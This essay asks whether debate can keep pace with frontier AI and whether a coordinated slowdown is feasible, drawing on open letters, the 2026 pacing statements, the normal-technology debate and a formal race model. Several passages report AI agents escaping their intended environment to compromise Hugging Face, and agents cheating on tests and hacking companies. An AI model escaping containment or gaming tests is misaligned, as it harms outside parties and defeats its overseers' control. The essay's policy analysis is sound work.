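# Can public and expert debate keep pace with AI, and is an agreed slowdown realistic?

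## What keeping pace and slowing by agreement mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies build general-purpose models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and other data and can then hold a conversation, write software, work on scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. The models have improved fast. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, estimated in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they took four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, including his own.

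That speed has raised two questions: whether public and expert debate can keep up well enough for a society to steer AI at all, and whether the companies and governments competing to build it could agree to slow down. The questions are linked because companies and governments won't agree to slow down unless they see a reason to, and a well-informed debate achieves little if nobody can act on it.

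### Frontier AI and the ways to slow it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. In the United States, those are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their main input is compute, the computing power used to train and run the models, which comes from specialised chips. Many proposals for slowing AI target these chips because few firms can make the best ones, and because a government can count physical objects, or refuse to export them, far more easily than it can track ideas.

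Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. A model writes code and runs experiments for its successor, which arrives sooner and does that work better, so the next interval may be shorter again. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that this had begun across the industry and was the main reason progress had sped up since the summer. If he is right, new questions will arise faster, leaving less time to debate each one.

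People who want restraint propose different measures. A pause is a temporary halt to training or developing models beyond a stated level. A moratorium is a ban, by law or treaty, that stays in force until stated conditions are met. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, proposed a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, its supporters would lift the ban only when scientists broadly agreed that the work could go ahead safely and the public strongly supported it. Either condition might take decades to meet, or might never be met.

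Pacing is milder than both. It means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Their request leaves open when those tools should be used. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, and in the same paragraph argued for slowing down. Readers therefore learn little from a headline about an executive who wants to slow AI unless they know which kind of slowing the executive means.

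### Three tests of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" sounds like one achievement, but a society can pass or fail three separate tests:

1. Noticing. Does debate pick up a new capability while the knowledge is still useful?
2. Judging. Do experts, and then a wider public, reach a view of what the capability means and what to do about it before events overtake them?
3. Changing course. Once people hold that view, can it still alter what companies and governments do?

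An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how one test can be met without the others. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, AI models that pursue a task over many steps on their own, escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. Outsiders noticed, but only because something had gone wrong. Expert judgement followed within weeks, when Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no company had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring its models well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. The course of development changed somewhat, since OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work, but the company made that decision itself. It is less clear whether a judgement formed outside the company could have had the same effect.

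Institutional lag is the delay between a change in a technology and the response of law, expert bodies and public debate. Amodei illustrates it with Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a whole day to say hello. Writers on technology policy often call this lag the "pacing problem", a different sense of "pacing" from the one above. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) traces it partly to the public, who adopt new tools quickly and soon expect better ones, and partly to governments that have become less able to adapt. On this account, popularity lengthens the lag, because a tool that millions of people like is well established before any legislature has looked at it.

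Whether a delay means failure depends on how long it lasts compared with the period in which the technology remains easy to change. A law that arrives ten years late can still work if the harms build up slowly and people can undo them.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the trouble with that period in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argued that early on people can control a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, whereas "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This is the Collingridge dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the harms are hard to foresee because a young technology is still changing, and its effects only show once firms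 have turned it into products, scaled it up and worked it into economic and social life. The same process makes the technology harder to control, because by then investors have money in it and customers depend on it.

Amodei thinks that slowing AI development in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 there was plenty to study, but Berkowitz (2026) observed in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that with so much money at stake, it was hard to imagine companies holding back.

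Collingridge still saw ways to control technology. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, including choosing technologies whose errors people can correct later, keeping several technical options open, and preventing any one of them from becoming too entrenched. He preferred many small units of production to a few very large ones that rely on expensive, specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI looks a lot like the arrangement he warned against, because a handful of companies develop it using enormous data centres.

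Whether his sequence of early and late stages fits AI is less clear. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and power. The assumption about timing looks especially doubtful for AI. Developers replace their models so often that society may depend on one model while knowing almost nothing about the next. That could combine the worst of both stages, or it could give society repeated chances to intervene, since every new model has its own early stage.

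### Three levels of agreement

In a slowdown by agreement, several parties accept restraint on condition that the others do too. This differs from a company or a country slowing down alone. Such an agreement can exist at three levels.

In a slowdown agreed among companies, developers promise one another to hold back. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that they halt work when evaluations find dangerous capabilities. The idea has expert support, at least in principle. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that companies should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But a deal among companies binds only those that join. It may also break competition law, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce look much like a cartel. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

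Within one country, a law can bind every developer on its territory and punish those who break it. American states have moved first, though a statute in New York or California does not bind a developer in Beijing. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called recent cases of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies a warning shot.

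An agreement between states could cover everyone who matters, but it is also the hardest kind to enforce because no court or police force has the power to compel the parties. Each government has to satisfy itself that the others are complying, and the means of doing so are called verification.

The levels depend on one another, which gives everyone a reason to wait. A company can say it cannot slow down without a law that binds its rivals, and a legislator can say a national law would only help foreign competitors. The employees who signed the July statement accepted both points. They argued that no company or country can slow things down alone, as summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

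### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known attempt at an agreed slowdown is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while other AI research continued. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules that outside auditors would check, while policymakers worked on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of compute, and liability for harm.

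Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in the field, signed the open letter, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk and eventually more than 31,000 others also signed.

No pause followed. Within days, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* that Sundar Pichai would not commit to one. Six months later, Gizmodo Australia's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun. That September, as the six months ended, Amazon announced it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

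The terms made this outcome likely. The signatories wanted a verifiable pause but named nobody to verify it, so a company that stopped could not have known whether its rivals had stopped too. Developers may also need about six months to prepare their next large training run, so even full compliance might have delayed very little.

On the three tests, the letter's supporters noticed early and offered a judgement, but they had no means of changing the companies' course. They may have had more effect on public debate. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI. In *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, gave it some of the credit for governments' new attention to AI. But chatbots were spreading so quickly that year that governments might well have taken notice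 without it.

### 2026 and the positions in dispute

In 2026 the subject became practical politics. On 13 July more than 200 economists, researchers and executives urged governments to prepare for an upheaval that could exceed the Industrial Revolution, the law firm CMS (2026) reported. The employees' statement came on 28 July. The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's partial pause followed in August, according to Axios. On 12 September Amodei published his first essay, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both endorsed. Between 23 and 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, China and the United States agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. In the November midterm elections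 the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, and with it, Parekh reported, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next.

People draw different lessons from this record. Some think informed debate can steer AI and has started to. Others reply that competition defeats restraint, even when the competitors are sincerely worried. Some expect rivals to reach an agreement out of self-interest, since losing control of AI would hurt them all, and others, like Amodei, would slow AI development without stopping it. People who agree on these questions may still disagree about who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but objects to leaving the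 remedy to the head of a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

The disagreement is partly about values, but much of the rest is about facts. The two sides differ on how fast AI capabilities advance compared with expert knowledge and law, and on whether public concern changes what governments and companies decide or only what they say. They interpret the history of warnings and treaties about earlier technologies differently. They also disagree about whether the US and Chinese governments want a slowdown enough to accept the sacrifices it would require, and whether inspectors could detect a violation before the violator benefited from it.

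## The case that informed debate can steer AI

People who put their hopes in debate claim that awareness of the risks gives a society ways to steer AI. They also claim that society has more time to do so than the headlines about each new model suggest, because people and organisations take up new technology slowly. It is possible to accept either claim without the other, and the best-known defenders of the claim about time dislike much of what the campaigners for awareness want governments to do.

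### Who believes that awareness can steer AI

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a moratorium. Prince Harry, who signed it, wrote that the test of progress is "not how fast we move, but how wisely we steer" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Bengio, who also signed, wanted scientists to work out how to design AI that cannot harm people, and the public to have "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future".

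The list of signatories was unusually broad. It included Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pope's adviser on AI and two American evangelical leaders. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The number of signatories later passed 71,000, including 5,000 who signed through the campaign group Ekō.

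The organisers offered no plan for enforcing a moratorium. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* recounts that Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called the statement counterproductive and silly for that reason. Ball thought a real ban would need a global body able to stop everyone, and that such a body might be worse than the danger. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to carry out. Both points seem right. People can agree on a goal before they know how to reach it, but they may never find an acceptable way to reach this one.

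### Routes from awareness to action

Awareness has to reach somebody who can change what a company or a government does. Scientists and public intellectuals rarely have that power themselves, but they can make a subject respectable. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war in a single sentence. The stated aim was to make such concerns easier to voice. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all signed. A reader of Mowshowitz's blog who sometimes talks to policymakers said that officials know they don't know what matters, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting. That is one anonymous person's experience, but it is a plausible account of how agendas change.

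Employees are closer to the decisions. Frontier companies compete for a limited pool of researchers, and a company whose staff distrust it will find it harder to keep them or hire others. In February 2026 more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI publicly backed Anthropic's refusal to let its models serve domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Employees' leverage may not last, because companies will need their researchers less if AI models take over AI research, which is the development that worries these employees most.

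Voters can reward legislators who impose rules on companies that won't restrain themselves. The companies accept this, at least in principle. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that OpenAI wanted democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, to set the rules. But voters and legislators need information as well as concern. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argued that democratic decisions about the pace of AI are impossible unless companies disclose more about how they train frontier models and use them internally.

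Financial pressure is probably the weakest route for now. A business could refuse to buy from a reckless developer, but *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (Dunham, 2026) reports one workplace expert's view that employers are caught in their own prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by pressing on whatever the others do, though all would be better off holding back. Insurers could demand proof of safety before covering a company that builds or uses AI agents, and would have good reason to if courts made those companies pay for damage the agents caused. Investors mostly push against restraint. About 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, and a third of American wealth was in the same shares, according to the estimate in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

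### The employees' statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the best recent example of how these routes work. Soon after its launch on 28 July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed it, and by 2 August the programmer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324. The signatories reasoned that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that society might then need more time, and that nobody has yet built the tools to gain it collectively.

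They therefore asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions that would let countries deliberately control how fast automated AI research advances. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

That restraint was deliberate. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, admired how the drafters separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, preferred "pace" to "pause", and left the worst dangers unnamed. This allowed people who disagreed about almost everything else to sign. Ball, who had attacked the superintelligence statement nine months earlier and now worked at OpenAI, signed. He did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao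 signed because he thought humanity's survival depended on slowing the race.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, thought the drafters had conceded too much to achieve this breadth. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or an over 90% chance of destroying civilisation. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He still called the statement progress.

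The share of staff who signed also varied by company. Andrew Trask compared the names with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% overall. These figures understate support among researchers if LinkedIn's totals include sales and office staff. Many senior people signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Still, the great majority of staff did not, which could reflect disagreement, caution or lack of time.

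### Why a public statement can do more than private worry

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. The organisers of the 2023 and 2025 statements gave the same aim in almost the same words.

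Suppose a hundred researchers work at a company, all of them privately worried, and each would speak up only if at least thirty colleagues did so too. Each sees ninety-nine people getting on with their work and concludes that the others are content, so nobody speaks. A researcher whose friend confides the same worry still knows of only two worried people, including themselves. Now suppose that forty names appear on a public list. Everybody can see that the threshold has been passed, and everybody knows that the others can see it, so the remaining sixty can speak as well, even though no one has become more worried.

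The same reasoning applies to companies. Chief executives who would slow down if their rivals did need to know that their rivals are also willing, and the rivals need to know the same about them. Private assurances are a poor way to establish this, because an executive can give them to one person and deny them to the next, while a signed public statement is harder to disown.

This works only where doubts about each other hold people back. A company that would gain by racing ahead while its rivals kept their word would still be tempted to do so after everyone had declared their concern, so the companies also need verification. Schulman seems to have had this in mind, since he also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

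A public list also has less effect when signatories withhold their names. On launch day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories did so, according to a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Their signatures raised the total, but colleagues looking for allies learned less from them. And a list can create common knowledge only of the views stated in its text. After July, everyone in the industry knew that many colleagues wanted the option of a slowdown, but not how many would want to use it.

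Public statements can also backfire. Mowshowitz was at first glad of the March 2023 pause letter, but later decided he had been wrong. In his view, opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who raises the dangers of AI, by pretending that they all wanted a pause in 2023. If he is right, the letter did create common knowledge, but of a false claim about what those people wanted.

It is hard to say how much the employees' July statement changed. Altman said he had discussed pacing with White House officials and OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so staff there were hardly forcing a reluctant management. Anthropic had already called in early June for the world to have the option of a slowdown. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that within days OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could arrange one. Both companies endorsed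 the July statement.

Pressure from staff would have mattered more at Google and Meta. Meta declined to comment and Google did not initially respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). On the day the statement appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published his own manifesto. He argued that putting superintelligence in everyone's hands would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

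OpenAI paused some of its work that summer, but Altman attributed the pause to the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took the pause as a good sign. In her view, pacing means that companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they must. By then several people who had led safety work at OpenAI had left, including Joshua Achiam, who had signed the July statement, and they could no longer press the company from within.

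### The argument that society has more time

The case that society has time comes mainly from an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will change society as electricity and other powerful general-purpose technologies have, through a long chain of steps that each take time.

Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as the language model. Companies then build products on it, such as a code editor. Individuals start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. A better model directly speeds up the first stage but does much less for the others. Doctors, for instance, will not let a chatbot make their diagnoses just because it has improved, since they answer to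 malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulators. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Society therefore has many points at which to intervene and needn't "fret as much about the speed of capability development". Access to a model also doesn't mean that people use it. Almost a year after OpenAI put its "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. If this is right, debate can lag behind AI development as long as it stays ahead of deployment in hospitals, courts and offices.

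In April 2025, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, debated Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan argued that it does, because an AI model has to learn much of what it needs inside real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences and people are reluctant to be experimented on. Cotra asked what would happen if companies could train models on code, games and simulations, and the skills carried over to messier work. Narayanan agreed that this would count against his argument.

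She worried most that companies might use AI almost entirely to develop better AI. The outside world would then see modest products for a few years, followed by a sudden jump that left no time for a considered response. She also pointed out that adoption is slow only on average. The most cautious hospital takes decades to change, but one user is enough to cause the first disaster, and criminals do not wait for regulators or professional bodies.

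Narayanan expected the effects to stay gradual whatever happened inside the companies. He thought that if there was no early warning, the most likely reason would be that people had not measured the right things. He compared preparing for a sudden leap to taking costly precautions because aliens might land tomorrow. But Cotra asked him to imagine a trial showing that high-school students could make smallpox with AI's help. He said he could then accept some version of a pause, provided the evidence was strong and the pause would keep the capability from attackers. They also agreed that companies should have to reveal how much they rely on AI internally. Narayanan said his views would change substantially if companies were handing AI broad authority over their own work.

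Events since then have supported Cotra's side more. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, and Amodei has since said that the process has begun across the industry. "Nowhere close" is no longer accurate, though writing code is only part of research, so AI does not yet have the broad authority that Cotra described.

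The Hugging Face breach is also awkward for them because one of the two OpenAI models involved was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. It did harm outside OpenAI before anyone had deployed it, let alone adopted it. In their favour, Hugging Face showed the kind of resilience they recommend by detecting and containing the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

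In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position and clarified its limits in *AI as Normal Technology*. They wrote that slow adoption supports their forecast of slow effects on jobs, but that their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Here they largely concede Cotra's point about harmful uses. The argument that slow adoption gives extra time is therefore fairly strong for employment or medicine, but weak for hacking or bioterrorism.

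To address those dangers, they want governments to strengthen society's defences through ordinary policymaking. They distrust what they call extraordinary intervention, which restricts activity before harm has appeared, burdens companies that did not cause it, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. They also doubt such intervention would last, since rival states can match the best models within months and AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. But they warn that governments that neglect resilience now may later be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

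In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, critics who expect superintelligence soon dispute their timing and reject six of their theses, including slow diffusion, strict speed limits and the idea that people can control an AI model without giving it the right goals. Toner (2025), in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, identifies the question behind much of this disagreement, which is whether AI can do everything that AI researchers do. If it can, progress feeds on itself until something like computing power limits it. If research still needs human judgement or trials in real organisations, those will slow it down. At the time, she thought nobody yet knew the answer.

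### Whether warnings speed up the race

Another objection is that awareness makes things worse. Warning people that AI could become the most powerful technology in history also advertises it, and some will conclude that they should build it first.

Two founders provide evidence for this. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning of human extinction by AI, had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up work on human-level AI, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but he was in a position to know. Musk's record is suggestive too. He co-founded OpenAI, and in 2021 his foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In 2023 he signed the institute's pause letter and launched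 xAI, a new competitor. Fear clearly did not stop him from competing, but this doesn't prove that it made him compete, since he might have done so anyway.

In 2026, however, the US government held back AI models after learning how dangerous they were. Axios reported that the Trump administration began to act as a gatekeeper for the industry when Anthropic disclosed in April that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Export controls then led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But these measures only limited release, and a government can restrict what companies sell while urging them to build faster. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments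 to accept catastrophic risks.

Some critics go further and call the advertising a deliberate way to promote products or to win rules that shut out smaller rivals. O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knew was sincere. He suspected that such charges come partly from a fear that the danger is real. He is probably right about his colleagues' sincerity, but sincere people can still propose rules that suit their employers, so each proposal needs judging on its merits.

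The better reply to the objection is that companies no longer need a warning to notice superintelligence. In 2015 a warning could perhaps bring human-level AI to the attention of a founder who would otherwise have ignored it. In 2026 companies openly pursue superintelligence with enormous sums of money, but a warning can still change how much they think it is worth. Tristan Harris, a campaigner on the harms of technology who signed the superintelligence statement, argued that neither the United States nor China "wins" by building something far smarter than itself that it cannot control.

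## The case that competition defeats restraint

People who think competition defeats restraint expect the race to go on even if Harris is right that nobody wins by building something uncontrollable. They think each party's incentives drive the race, so worried and well-informed people will end up racing just as reckless ones would.

### Why racing is each side's best reply

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3 points, because they still sell good products and avoid most of the danger. If both race, each gets 1, because neither gains a lead and the danger is high. If one races while the other slows down, the one that races takes the market and gets 5, and the other gets 0. The table gives A's result first.

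| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A doesn't know what B will do, but racing is better for A either way. If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had slowed.

More awareness doesn't help A and B, because A would still do best to race even if B promised to slow down and kept its word. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence apply the same reasoning to states. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) explain this argument in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and then dispute it.

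This result depends on the payoffs, though. A payoff of 5 makes sense only if a company racing alone usually wins something it can control. If the company expected a good chance of disaster, the 5 might drop below 3, and the company would do best to slow down whenever it trusted B to do the same. Rivals also deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that breaks its word can expect retaliation. That makes cheating less tempting unless one burst of speed could win the race for good.

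### *Racing to the Precipice*

Real companies have more than two options, because they can cut precautions a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams can do this while competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins. The AI then works as intended with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

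Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then face the same choice, pick the same safety level *s*, and win with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ* on average. Its expected loss is *ε*/*n*, from the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams keep lowering safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

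The maximum *μ* shows how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At *μ* = 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the whole gap between the best and worst possible teams. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
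| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity between teams raises the risk in every case. Adding teams usually raises it too, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. At *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

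Telling teams each other's capabilities can raise or lower the risk. A team that knows only its own capability has a reason to gamble if it is weak. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it sets its safety according to its lead. If it is far ahead, it can take every precaution, and if it is barely ahead, it drops nearly all of them to keep the runner-up from overtaking. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that racing between states is hardest to avoid when they are nearly level. In the table, moderate enemies are safer when they know every team's capability than when they know only their own, but for two bitter enemies at *μ* = 2, the same knowledge raises the risk from 33% to 42%.

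This complicates the case for companies disclosing more about their internal progress. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, so they can use information only to race better. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. They suggest lowering enmity through joint projects and shared aims, and think that teams on better terms might agree to take more care than competition alone would allow.

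### How well the model fits today's companies

In some respects the model fits the industry of 2026 well. A handful of companies compete closely, and many precautions, such as longer testing before release, slow them down. They can study each other's released models but not unreleased ones, which puts them somewhere between the two more dangerous columns of the table.

So far, an AI company has not had to be first to succeed. Several companies release models within months of each other and earn billions from them, and one that falls behind can catch up. Recursive self-improvement might change this if the first company to master it gained a permanent lead, but no company has done so yet.

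Precautions don't always slow a company down. Businesses won't buy an AI agent that deletes their files, so some of the work on controlling models also makes them easier to sell. A follower's speed also depends partly on the leader's, because the follower can distil the leader's model, which means training its own model on the leader's answers. Revell (2026) reported in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* that Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told Congress that Chinese firms distil American models.

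The model also treats a disaster as no worse than a hated rival's victory. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than coming second will take more care than the formulas predict. These differences suggest that the real race is milder than the modelled one.

Two other differences, however, suggest that the real race is more dangerous than the model. In the model only the winner can cause a disaster, but the Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased prototype from a company that had not won the race. The teams in the model also know exactly how much danger each cut to safety adds. Real companies disagree about that, and the company that most underestimates the danger will tend to cut the most, which makes it more likely to come first.

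### Four pressures on the companies

#### Revenue and investors

In May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, according to Fortune (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which was considered disappointing even though it was 45% higher than in the previous quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the disappointing result partly to a period when rivals' models had improved relative to Anthropic's. If this is right, a few months of slightly weaker models were enough to hold back its revenue noticeably.

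Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus for its October share offering. That is about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company has to keep growing fast. It had also been competing with OpenAI for investors. When Anthropic first filed to go public in June, some analysts thought that whichever company listed first might have a decisive advantage, because investors might be unwilling to fund two such large offerings, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

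Anthropic's October filing, made six weeks after Amodei called for pacing the frontier, shows how hard this pressure is to escape. Mowshowitz takes the company's core business plan to be "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors in the same filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

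Still, investors can't simply order Anthropic to race, because its founders will largely keep control after the listing. The company has $131 billion on hand, and more cash came in than went out in the first half of the year, so it could afford a delay of some months. A long delay would be hard because of the spending commitments the founders chose to take on.

#### Talent

Researchers generally want to work on the best models with the most chips, so a company that slows down may lose them to one that doesn't. The events of 2026 offer little direct evidence for this, and some against it. The employees' July statement and the departure of safety leaders from OpenAI suggest that a company can also lose staff by going too fast. But employees who own shares lose money if restraint lowers the share price, even if they sincerely worry about the risks.

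#### National security

Governments see AI as a source of military and economic power, and many people in the industry agree. According to Semafor, Amodei argued in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He thought these two aims sometimes conflicted.

The government can also put pressure on a company directly. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the military uses of its models, and Nolan lists the Pentagon among the business risks that Anthropic disclosed to investors. The dispute wasn't about how fast Anthropic built its models, but other companies will have noticed that they can lose an important customer by showing restraint.

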